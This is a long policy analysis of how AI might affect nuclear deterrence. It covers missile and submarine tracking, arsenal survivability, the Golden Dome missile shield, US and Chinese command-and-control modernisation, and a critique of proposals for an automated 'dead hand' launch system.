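Software could learn which roads, shelters and support vehicles a missile brigade uses, and use those patterns to narrow the search for its trucks between sightings. Crews can respond by changing their habits or moving at night. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* also mentions attacks on the satellites, which would leave the software with nothing to analyse.

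Finally, the attacker has to hit the truck, which may drive away before a missile arrives. Ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to reach their targets, and cruise missiles take hours. The attacker could send new coordinates to a missile in flight, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the link or divert the warhead. A ballistic warhead also cannot change course after its release, about ten minutes into the flight.

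The alternative is to bombard everywhere the truck could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes up to a dozen nuclear warheads if the truck has to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can use many roads or drive across country. Attacking 50 trucks would take 600 warheads at 12 per truck, or 1,800 at 36 per truck, which is slightly more than the United States has deployed. A better classifier would not reduce these numbers, but more frequent tracking would if the missiles could use it.

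### Tracking a submarine

Sound travels much further through seawater than light or radio waves do, so navies hunt submarines mainly with passive sonar, which means listening for their machinery and propellers. A modern missile submarine is very quiet, and the sea is full of noise from waves, animals and ships. AI can help separate a submarine's faint, regular hum from that noise.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*, 2026), Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve submarine detection. He calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

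Even a real improvement in sonar software may not change much. In the simplest case, sound spreads evenly in all directions and its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so software that could pick out a signal four times fainter would double the sonar's range. This would help a navy guarding a strait, but it would make little difference to one searching an ocean without knowing where to start.

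Distance limits magnetic detection even more sharply. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect it from ten times further away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that conventional instruments can detect a hull well treated to reduce its magnetism from a few hundred metres. A superconducting quantum sensor might detect it from a few kilometres, and a sensor at the theoretical limit from perhaps ten. The Earth's field fluctuates by far more than the signals such a sensor would have to detect.

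American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and remain within range of targets in Russia. Suppose that a drone carries a reliable sensor with a range of five kilometres, so that it searches a strip ten kilometres wide:

120 km/h × 24 hours × 10 km = 28,800 square kilometres a day

Searching the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 aerial drones in constant flight, or 100,000 underwater drones moving at a tenth of the speed. Fetter and Sankaran compare these figures to the total numbers of commercial aircraft in the air and ships at sea at any moment. A submarine would also keep moving after a drone found it.

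Radar satellites might detect a fast submarine near the surface by the waves it raises, which can be 10 to 20 centimetres high, but their operators would need to know where to look. A missile submarine on patrol has no reason to go fast near the surface, and one moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves.

Those who expect "transparent" oceans trust large networks of sensors more than any one device. An article from City St George's, a London university, describes how engineers could turn undersea internet cables into microphones by measuring tiny strains in their optical fibres. In principle, a single cable could detect a submarine crossing an ocean basin. Cheap uncrewed vessels would carry sonar and magnetometers, and AI would combine the results. Asia Times reports that David Stupples, a professor at the university, thinks such developments could make the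 oceans transparent in the mid-2030s.

China plans a five-layer network of this sort, according to Defense One's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. Some Chinese articles claim that such a system could reduce the survivability of enemy submarines to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reply that this would take several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how each target sounds. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during anti-submarine drills near Vladivostok, but drills near the Russian coast provide little evidence of how well they could track submarines in the middle of the Pacific.

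A sensor network would be more dangerous near ports and straits, where it might detect a submarine on its way out so that a vehicle could follow it. Fetter and Sankaran think that only a nuclear-powered underwater drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance, and that the submarine could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys. Submarines that have to stay close to home have less room to hide. China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol, and they are much noisier than American or Russian boats, according to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to protected waters, from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States.

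OpenAI uses a thought experiment to raise a different objection to confident forecasts. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, then by 2040 navies would have sensors that today's planners do not expect until long after their submarines retire. OpenAI offers no evidence that this speed-up will happen, but the example shows that any forecast for "the coming decades" assumes research will continue at about its present pace. Even with faster research, magnetic signals would still weaken with the cube of distance, but researchers might find signals that nobody has thought of measuring. The main uncertainty is whether any such signals exist.

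### How many weapons would survive?

A simple formula shows how better tracking would affect a force of mobile missiles:

survivors = launchers × (1 − chance of being found × chance of being destroyed once found)

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker destroys 90% of those it finds. If the attacker finds half, it destroys 45 and 55 survive. If it finds 95%, about 15 survive. Even if it found all 100, ten would survive because the attacker's weapons sometimes miss or fail.

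To find a launcher, the attacker must detect it, recognise it and keep track of it until a weapon arrives. If the chances of success at these steps are 60%, 70% and 80%, the combined chance is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, and 70 launchers survive. If AI raised the chance of recognition to 95% and changed nothing else, 59 would survive. The attacker would have to improve every step to get the number of survivors close to 15.

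Missile defence changes the result most when few missiles are left. The table assumes that every surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead, and that the attacker's defences can stop 12 missiles.

| Share of launchers found | Missiles that survive | Missiles that get past the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 88 |
| 50% | 55 | 43 |
| 95% | about 15 | about 3 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

The same defence stops about a fifth of the missiles in the second row and four-fifths of those in the third. A defence that would be almost useless against a full attack could weaken a retaliation by the few missiles that survive a first strike.

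The model leaves out silos, submarines and bombers, and assumes the victim does not launch on warning. It also doesn't account for weapons the attacker wastes on decoys, or for whether the victim's leaders can still send an order. It gives only averages. If each launcher's fate were independent, the chance of destroying all 100, with a 95% chance of finding each one, would be about one in six million. In practice the outcomes would be linked. A type of decoy that fools the software once may fool it everywhere, while a stolen copy of the dispersal plan could reveal where every launcher is.

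The formula also doesn't show how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Three nuclear warheads on three cities would be a catastrophe that few leaders would risk for any gain. But the country under threat may worry that an attacker would accept the risk in a desperate crisis, or would believe its own software's estimate that no warheads would get through.

### What recent attacks and models add

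For decades, analysts relied on the 1991 Gulf War, in which American pilots had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. CSIS argues that Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 is a closer example, because Israel had far more at stake and had prepared for years. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's prewar force. By the formula, if it destroyed 90% of the launchers it found, it found about 37% of the force. Iran also fired far fewer missiles than its surviving launchers could have carried, so an attacker can evidently suppress launchers that it does not destroy. Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles, later ones contained only tens, and a planned barrage of 1,000 never came.

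CSIS attributes this to a combination of intelligence agents, drones smuggled into Iran and precision strikes, so the campaign provides little evidence about AI. It may better show how much human spying can achieve before any software is involved. Israeli aircraft could also operate over Iran, and the United States could not count on its aircraft being able to do the same over China.

In the same month, Ukraine hid small drones in cargo trucks, drove them into Russia and attacked heavy bombers at their bases. It hit about 40 aircraft, and some experts think it damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers. The bombers were easy to find because they were parked in the open at known airfields. The attack showed that cheap weapons can destroy expensive ones, which matters for any nuclear force left unprotected at its base.

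CSIS also estimated how much of China's nuclear force would survive an American first strike, using a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. CSIS found that no Chinese silo missiles would survive a strike today, and only two or three would in 2035, even if China had filled its new silos. Mobile missiles would be more likely to survive if China had dispersed them in time. But if American surveillance kept improving, a strike in the 2030s could leave China at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. This is the most alarming of the recent estimates, and it depends heavily on assumed chances of detection that nobody outside the two governments can check.

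Such a strike would still be very hard to carry out. CSIS thinks that if the United States kept half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, it would also need conventional cruise missiles, which lack the range to reach silos deep inside China. The United States might also have used up these missiles in the war that led to the crisis. CSIS adds that China's weakness comes from its own choices about what to build, so it does not show that all nuclear forces are vulnerable.

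The optimists and pessimists are partly describing different forces. CSIS looks at a country that relies on known silos, keeps its missile trucks in garrison and has noisy submarines. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable opponent should be able to offset the new sensors if it uses camouflage, concealment and deception, but they are unsure whether governments would consider this sufficient without also building more weapons. The evidence favours the side hiding its weapons, most clearly if it has quiet submarines and an ocean to patrol. It is weaker for missile trucks, because constant radar coverage now looks affordable, and weakest for a force that would need several hours of warning to leave its garrisons.

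### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States. His executive order of January 2025 called for protection against every kind of missile from any opponent, including Russia and China. The design has layers on land, at sea and in space. The space layer would include a network of satellites armed with interceptors, which no country has deployed.

The first stage is much more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, plans to connect and upgrade existing systems by 2028 to deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a decapitation strike on American leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and other technology that is not ready yet. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035, and that Congress had appropriated about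 $22.9 billion of this by April 2026. The CBO estimates that a system that fully met the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has put the figure at $3.6 trillion.

The armed satellites account for much of the difference. The CBO thinks they alone could cost more than $700 billion. The satellites circle the Earth in low orbit, so at any moment most of their interceptors are too far away to hit a given missile. An American Physical Society panel calculated that the United States might need at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit to stop one solid-fuel ICBM. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with the satellites if the price is unacceptable. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the Democrats, who are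 due to take control of Congress in January 2027, doubt that the project is needed or worth the cost.

Intercepting missiles from space would require extensive automation. An interceptor has to hit the rocket while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys, and a solid-fuel ICBM burns for only about three minutes. Confirming the launch and flying to the target take up most of that time, which may leave less than a minute to choose which satellites should fire. A person could hardly approve each shot, so commanders would more likely set the rules in advance and, at best, keep a human on the loop to supervise. A mistake might destroy a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts, which would be far less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch but could still start a crisis. Companies are already competing to build software to coordinate the armed satellites, and the Pentagon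 has dropped SpaceX and two others from the competition.

Many experts doubt that the full system would work. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026), an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, sees no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. The shield would have to cope with hundreds or thousands of missiles, along with decoys and weapons designed to defeat it. According to the article, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades without showing that any system can intercept even one long-range missile in the conditions of a nuclear attack. Smaller attacks would also be difficult to stop, because a dozen Russian or Chinese missiles could carry 60 warheads.

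Lamb and Grego list "a ragged retaliation", meaning whatever a country could still fire after a first strike, among the smaller attacks that some experts want to defend against. Rivals therefore consider missile defence and counterforce together. CSIS expects fewer than 30 Chinese warheads to survive, which would fall within the range that advocates of better defences hope to stop. Russia and China made the connection in a 2022 joint statement, which condemned American plans to combine global missile defence with precise non-nuclear weapons for "disarming strikes". China has since called Golden Dome a bid for "absolute security".

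Interceptors that protect against North Korea or attacks on American leaders could also block retaliation after an American first strike. American officials can say that they need this protection and have no plan to strike first, but a rival cannot verify their intentions. CSIS suggests that some defences would cause less alarm, such as short-range interceptors that can protect only missile silos. These would help American weapons survive but could not shield cities from retaliation.

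Russian and Chinese planners also have to decide now what to build for the 2030s. Missiles and submarines take years to develop and then serve for decades, so planners have reason to prepare for the shield described in the executive order, even if Congress never funds it. Russia has built weapons to get around such defences, and Chinese researchers fear what American sensors and interceptors could do together.

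## What is pushing the United States to automate?

Short warning times and doubts about whether weapons would survive an attack push all three countries to automate. A more ordinary pressure on the United States is that much of its NC3 equipment is old and the replacements are digital. The armed forces would be buying new satellites, aircraft and radios even without machine learning, but AI becomes much easier to add once that equipment turns everything it handles into data.

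### Replacing an ageing system

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that American NC3 consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They belong to several branches of the armed forces and date from different decades, and the Pentagon is replacing or upgrading them piece by piece. The table shows the main parts the primer describes.

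| Part | Present equipment | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites | Space-Based Infrared System, from 2011 | New infrared satellites, then many more in lower orbits |
| Warning radars | Several types on the ground | Periodic upgrades |
| Attack assessment | Computers that combine satellite and radar data | Periodic upgrades |
| Hardened communications satellites | Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, from 2010 | Evolved Strategic Satcom |
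| Airborne command post | E-4B, a Boeing 747 from the 1970s | E-4C, a converted newer 747 |
| Relay aircraft | E-6B, a Boeing 707 from 1989 | E-130J for messages to submarines |

The relay aircraft show how awkward the replacement is. The Navy plans to keep the E-6B flying until 2038, almost 50 years after the first one arrived. The E-130J will take over only its link to submarines, so another aircraft will be needed to launch land-based missiles if the control centres on the ground are lost. The Air Force began talking to companies about one in December 2025.

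The airborne command post is further along. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* reports that the programme will cost $13 billion, contractors in Ohio are converting four 747s, and the Air Force expects the first aircraft in the early 2030s. Cortino and Murphy give a later date, the mid to late 2030s, which may refer to the whole fleet.

Age is only part of the official case for doing all this now. Gebara (2026), testifying to Congress for the Air Force, pointed to rivals' progress in conventional, space and cyber weapons. In *On the Precipice*, a report for FAS, Hays (2026) argues that engineers designed the present architecture for a different world. China and Russia are fielding weapons that can attack satellites, and Russia may be planning to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Officials seeking funding have a reason to stress such threats, but the age of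 the aircraft is not in dispute.

In the latest official ten-year estimate, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) puts the cost of command, control, communications and early warning at $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Early warning accounts for $78 billion of this, communications for $41 billion and command and control for $35 billion. Only about half of the total, $79 billion, pays for modernisation, and the rest keeps existing systems running. Some of the modernisation money would buy many more satellites to detect and track missiles.

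The estimate follows plans from March 2024 and assumes that every programme stays on budget. The CBO expects the Pentagon's nuclear programmes as a whole to cost $78 billion more than their planned $572 billion if they overrun as similar ones have in the past. It doesn't divide the overrun among programmes. If NC3 overran at the same rate, it would cost another $21 billion:

154 × (78 ÷ 572) = 21

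Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth requested $71 billion for 2027. This newer figure is less useful because it covers missiles, submarines and bombers as well as NC3, and the Pentagon did not give NC3's share when it announced the request.

None of this money is labelled as a budget for AI, but it matters for automation because it pays for digital equipment. An analogue radio or display produces a sound or picture for a person to interpret and leaves little that a computer can use. Digital equipment produces data that engineers can store, combine with data from other sensors and use to train a model. They can also change what the equipment does by installing new software, without building a new radar or satellite. Hays expects the switch to digital equipment to bring more speed and resilience, and sees machine learning as both the greatest opportunity and the greatest challenge of modernisation.

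Moving to digital equipment makes AI easier to introduce, but the equipment can also run on fixed rules for its whole life. Someone still has to want AI, test it and get it approved for nuclear use.

### More data and more hackers

One reason to automate is that people cannot look at everything the sensors collect. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) reports that in 2014 the US Navy was using as little as 5% of its sensor data, and that only about a fifth of what its analysts retrieved was relevant to their task. These figures are old and do not describe nuclear warning, but the number of satellites has grown since, and the Pentagon plans to buy more.

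The problem is much older than AI. In 1966, a CIA inspector general complained that technical collection systems were swamping the agency's analysts. O'Brien, a weapons analyst who opposes automating launch, gives an example from 1962. American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the photographs only in January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis was over. During the crisis, American commanders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing of this evidence that nuclear warheads might be there.

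Software that matched the photographs might have made the crisis safer by alerting leaders to a danger they were overlooking. It would have had weeks to run, and analysts could have checked the result. This is a good argument for automating intelligence work before or early in a crisis, but a much weaker one for automation in the minutes after a missile warning, when the problem is usually too little data.

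Cyber defence is another reason to automate, and modernisation strengthens it. Hackers have more ways into a digital network than into old analogue equipment, and Hays adds that the Pentagon must now also worry about its suppliers. Congress requires an annual assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattacks, and in the fiscal 2024 defence act it also told the Pentagon to develop a defence plan based on actual threats. Machine learning suits this work because an intrusion may show up only as a small departure from normal traffic, spread over more records than people could read.

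Automation therefore creates demand for more automation, because the armed forces install digital equipment to replace what has worn out and then need software to guard it. A false alarm from such software would usually be less dangerous than a false report of missiles. But if the software responded by disconnecting a link, officers might lose communications during a crisis. The danger therefore depends partly on whether the software only alerts a person or acts by itself.

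### Two rivals and the value of speed

For most of the nuclear age, American planners had one large opponent. Saltzman (2026), in testimony for the Department of the Air Force, described the current task as "simultaneously deterring two near-peer nuclear-armed adversaries". For this, the department wants new missiles and bombers, and what Saltzman called an evolution of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

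A second opponent complicates planning because a warhead fired at Russia is no longer available to deter China. Suppose planners prepare ten options against each country. If the president might have to fight both at once, there are 100 possible pairs, and for each pair the planners have to check which weapons would be left. Computers are good at this kind of search, and conventional optimisation programs can do much of it without machine learning. The extra planning is therefore stronger evidence of a need for computers than of a need for AI.

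American doctrine also puts a high value on "decision advantage", the ability to understand a situation and act on it before an opponent can. The Pentagon's main programme for this is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services and of allies. Hays writes that the new NC3 has to fit in with that programme.

Speed matters in a conventional war because a mobile launcher may drive away before a slow commander decides to attack it. It usually matters less in nuclear retaliation, because most of the targets will still be there an hour later. The president gains from deciding quickly only if he wants to fire the land-based missiles before they are destroyed, or if he may soon be dead or out of contact. The doctrine therefore gives a clear reason to automate conventional operations, but a much narrower one to automate nuclear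 decisions.

However, nuclear and conventional operations increasingly share equipment. The hardened communications satellites serve both, and the Congressional Research Service notes that defence officials have discussed integrating their command systems and using commercial systems in future NC3. Shared equipment is therefore another way that an AI tool approved for conventional use could end up being used in nuclear assessments.

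Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while officials speak of human control over nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI, thinks this difference could cause complications for equipment that can serve both conventional and nuclear roles. Hays insists that nuclear safety must not be sacrificed for other modernisation goals.

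### The administration's drive for AI

President Trump has removed several restraints on AI in general. In January 2025 he revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, which he considered a barrier to American leadership. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 put competitiveness ahead of regulation. In November he launched the Genesis Mission to use AI to speed up research. The mission involves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads.

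These measures barely address nuclear command. The nuclear provisions of the Biden order that Trump revoked dealt with people who might misuse AI to make weapons and did not cover NC3. Saalman points out that the administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, so it has neither renewed nor explicitly withdrawn the commitment in the 2022 review to keep a human in the loop.

The military push also began before Trump returned to office. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced a unit to speed up the adoption of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The 15 intended uses included software development, command and control, and decision support. Trump's policies probably make it easier for officials to buy and use AI. This adds indirect pressure to automate the nuclear arsenal, because an official who already wanted AI for a nuclear task would face less resistance.

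### What Strategic Command has said

In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, told a conference of defence intelligence specialists that AI was a "force multiplier". He said that American superiority in AI and information technology would help to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, and that AI could get information to commanders faster and more efficiently. But he also said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us" and that NC3 would need strong protection against attack and manipulation.

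In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that STRATCOM "will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He wanted data scientists for this work, and advanced computing platforms that could handle information at several levels of secrecy. He saw new digital engineering tools as an opportunity "to bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He said AI would remain subordinate to people and repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop.

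Cotton said what STRATCOM would do and what it needed, but did not name an AI system that it was already using in NC3. If there was still a gap to bridge, adoption was presumably limited at the time. He also did not say whose decisions AI would speed up. It might help an officer choose which satellite link to repair, or help the president choose a strike option, and these carry very different risks.

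Cotton ruled out letting AI decide, but that leaves room for software that assesses a warning or recommends a response for a person to approve. Hays takes the testimony as a sign of growing momentum towards AI in NC3. That seems right as a description of what STRATCOM wanted, though not necessarily of how much progress it has made.

### Which uses are documented?

Saalman looked for evidence in official papers, news reports and company statements. The United States publishes more about AI and its nuclear forces than China or India, the other countries in the survey, so a long list of American findings may partly reflect greater openness. The table sorts the main findings by how close each is to a launch.

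| Function | State of the evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers, terminals and voice conferencing for the president | Potential use only | Nuclear communications |
| B-52 mission planning and use of resources | Indications of use | Operations of a nuclear-capable bomber |
| Sensor pods for the B-52 | Plans announced in 2023 | Sensing and communications |
| Drones that inspect the B-52's surface | Indications of use | Maintenance |
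| Predicting when F-35s will need repair | Programme office has chosen the software | Maintenance of a mainly conventional aircraft |
| AI pilots for a modified F-16 and an experimental drone | Flight tests | Testing of conventional aircraft |
| Modelling warheads and their materials | In use | Maintenance and design of the stockpile |
| Adjusting particle accelerators | In development | Research |

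Only the first two rows relate closely to the use of nuclear weapons, and neither shows AI helping to decide whether to use them. The first lists areas where the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center might use AI. The effect would depend on the task. Software that predicted a fault in the president's conference line would be fairly harmless, but software that summarised the conversation for him could influence his decision.

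Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident II submarine missile. The Minuteman III has a sophisticated navigation system, but it does not learn or adapt as an AI system might. Both missiles can steer themselves very accurately without AI.

The survey defines its subject broadly, including the experimental drone partly because it has flown in formation with an F-15E, which can carry nuclear bombs. In another test, in May 2024, the Air Force secretary rode in an AI-piloted F-16 that came within about 300 metres of one flown by a person. Such tests show that the Air Force is becoming more willing to trust AI in the air, and that trust might eventually spread to nuclear missions, but dogfighting is unrelated to launching a nuclear missile.

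### AI companies and the weapons laboratories

The best-known commercial involvement is at the national laboratories, which design and maintain American warheads. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 of the laboratories' scientists could use its latest models, including its o1 series of reasoning models. It also agreed to work with Microsoft to install a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

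The nuclear part of the agreement covers work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and to secure nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI researchers with security clearances assist in this work. The laboratories do not assess missile warnings or transmit launch orders, so a model on Venado has no direct part in either.

The laboratories had their own reasons to want AI before this agreement. An NNSA strategy released in March 2024 proposed using it to find new materials, speed up simulations, compare inspection data with the simulations' predictions and watch for defects in ageing warheads. These tools might make the arsenal cheaper to maintain or give designers new options, but they would not shorten the president's decision.

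The government also tests the companies' models for the harm they could do. In October 2024 the White House told the Energy Department to evaluate whether AI models create nuclear and radiological risks, and a task force of several agencies followed in November. A company's staff may therefore work with the government on nuclear subjects to keep a model from helping someone build a bomb. Reports that a company is "working on nuclear weapons" often don't specify whether they refer to this kind of work.

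### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Two American deterrence specialists have gone much further than any official. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States consider an AI system that could detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and order the launch. The title alludes to Russia's Perimeter system. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) described the idea as giving AI control of the launch button. That is a fair description of the final step, but it omits the president's earlier approval of the responses.

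The argument for automation starts with the president's decision time, which Lowther and McGiffin expected hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI to cut to six minutes at most. They quoted an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, it would cover only about 550 kilometres in that time, so it would have to be launched from near the American coast. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that such missiles were still in development.

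O'Brien replied that little had changed. Long-range gliders such as Russia's Avangard do not arrive sooner than ordinary ICBMs. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could destroy a port but could not reach STRATCOM's headquarters in inland Nebraska. Submarines with cruise missiles could surprise Washington, but dozens of Soviet submarines might have done so in the Cold War, and the government responded by spreading its leaders among several sites. This is a good answer to the claim that the danger is new, but it is less reassuring about the danger itself, which O'Brien accepts has existed for decades.

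Software also cannot respond to an attack that the sensors have missed, and Lowther and McGiffin were worried largely about weapons that are hard to detect. An automatic system would help most against a large ICBM attack, which already leaves the president more time than other kinds of attack do.

Their next premise was that deterrence depends on an opponent believing that the United States will detect an attack and answer it. If American leaders might be too slow, the opponent might think a surprise attack could succeed. This is less persuasive because not all of the arsenal depends on a prompt order. O'Brien pointed out that some American missile submarines are always at sea, and suggested that they could carry a "letter of last resort", as British submarines already do, with sealed instructions for their captains to open if the government had been destroyed. Retaliation could then follow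 hours or days later, without any machine deciding that an attack had happened.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives to automation but thought each had serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains, but many Americans would die before it responded. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, which they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, leaving them equally little time to respond, in the hope of forcing them to negotiate. They believed a similar threat had produced the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, but thought China might refuse to take part.

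Their objection to the first alternative also applies to their own proposal. Automatic retaliation doesn't stop incoming warheads, so if deterrence failed, just as many Americans would die in the first strike. It could save the missiles still in their silos and make retaliation certain. O'Brien thought there were cheaper ways to make it certain, including mobile command posts, backup communications, and restoring in-flight refueling to the president's aircraft so that he could stay in the air longer.

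The last premise was that AI could do the job. As evidence, Lowther and McGiffin cited AI's success at the board game Go and a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that tries to make sense of sequences of events. They cautioned that a program can play Go millions of times but cannot practise nuclear war, and that AI might help only "to a small degree". They said they cared less about which solution was chosen than about getting people to take the shortage of time seriously.

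O'Brien's strongest reply is that an automatic system, unlike a Go program, could not count on complete and accurate data. In a crisis, an opponent would try to deceive American sensors, and in a war it might destroy them or the links that carry their data. The system would then have to determine whether a satellite had stopped transmitting because of a nuclear attack, a conventional attack or a broken part. If its designers made it cautious enough to ignore such losses, it might also fail in its purpose of responding to a real attack.

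About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described a more detailed version in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After taking office, the president would go through attack scenarios with his advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show him which of his earlier choices best fit the attack. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorise the launch itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the opponent he had done so, in the hope that it would back down.

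They also proposed a safeguard in which several algorithms of different designs would check the data, and a person would have to step in if the algorithms disagreed. Suppose each of three algorithms wrongly reported an attack in one case out of 1,000. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in one case out of a billion. But they might all receive the same faulty satellite data, or share a mistaken assumption from their training. If such a shared fault made all three wrong in one case out of 10,000, the combined error rate would be at least 100,000 times higher than if their errors were independent.

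Calling in a person when the algorithms give conflicting results is sensible, but it brings back the delay in the cases that are hardest to judge. Lowther and McGiffin maintain that their design gives AI no authority to decide, because the president has already chosen how to respond to a certain attack. In automatic mode, however, the system decides whether that attack has occurred, and most of the danger lies in that decision.

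Manual mode is easier to defend. Presidents do not take part in their subordinates' nuclear war exercises, so a president who had thought through several scenarios in advance would be better prepared, though he could do this with his advisers and a binder. A prompt on a screen might help him remember his reasoning, but it might also push him towards a choice he had made in calmer conditions for a different kind of attack.

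The proposal's automatic mode is incompatible with STRATCOM's promise to keep a human in the loop. The proposal is therefore poor evidence of what the US government intends, though it does show how far some specialists think the United States should automate because time is short.

### How much of a priority is nuclear AI?

In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, said that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for the time being. The department was more interested in using AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, and had recently used it to support analysis and planning for operations in Iran. They did see continued progress in one nuclear area, the cybersecurity of NC3.

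The other evidence mostly supports them. The uses Saalman could document are mainly in maintenance, testing and research, and most of the modernisation money is going into satellites, aircraft and communications. Cotton was asking for data scientists in 2025, which suggests STRATCOM was still building the staff it would need. Secret programmes could change this picture, but no public evidence points to a rush to automate launch decisions.

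Their judgement is about the Pentagon's priorities, though, and nuclear forces can acquire AI without being a priority. An intelligence tool bought for use against Iran might later help to assess whether Russia is preparing an attack. Planning software bought for conventional forces might later be used for nuclear targeting, especially where conventional and nuclear forces share networks. The new NC3 satellites and aircraft will also probably serve for decades, as the old ones have. Priorities may change in that time, and a later commander who wanted more automation could add much of it by changing the software.

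## What is pushing China to automate?

China is building most of its nuclear warning system now, whereas the United States is replacing parts of one that dates back to the 1950s. China is doing so because it seems to be changing how it would retaliate. For decades it planned to survive a nuclear attack, then take its warheads out of storage and fire back. It now appears to want the option of firing before the enemy's warheads land, which would require it to detect an attack, assess it and decide how to respond within minutes. Chinese researchers also fear that the United States will use AI to find the missiles China would retaliate with, and Xi Jinping has told the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

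### From a small force to early warning counterstrike

Chinese leaders originally wanted few nuclear weapons. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. By the 1980s China could strike back at Soviet cities. Its leaders considered that enough, so they stopped enlarging the force and producing material for warheads. As late as 2019 China had only about 290 warheads, mostly for missiles that could not reach the American mainland.

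*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) describes the traditional Chinese view that a country with a secure second-strike force does not need early warning, because it can wait until after an attack to retaliate.

In 2013 the Academy of Military Science, the main research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote in its textbook *The Science of Military Strategy* that China could fire back after "truly ascertaining that the enemy has already launched nuclear missiles against us" but before those missiles exploded. This is launch on warning, which China calls early warning counterstrike. A 2020 textbook with the same title leaves out the idea but calls for missiles that stay on fairly high alert and can launch soon after an order. Cheng infers that China wants to be able to launch quickly without committing itself to firing before impact. That is plausible,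 but the omission is weak evidence for it.

Better evidence comes from what China has built and practised. The table draws mainly on Cheng's survey.

| Element | What outsiders have observed or reported | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites | Three, named TJS-2, TJS-5 and TJS-6 | China describes them as telecommunications satellites |
| Large warning radars | At least five sites, from Xinjiang in the west to Shandong and Zhejiang on the coast | How well they work with the satellites |
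| Silos | About 320 in three desert fields, which US intelligence says China is bringing into the new posture | How many hold armed missiles |
| Alert duty | Drills in "high alert duty", with part of the missile force at heightened readiness | Whether this prepares for launch on warning or only for faster retaliation |
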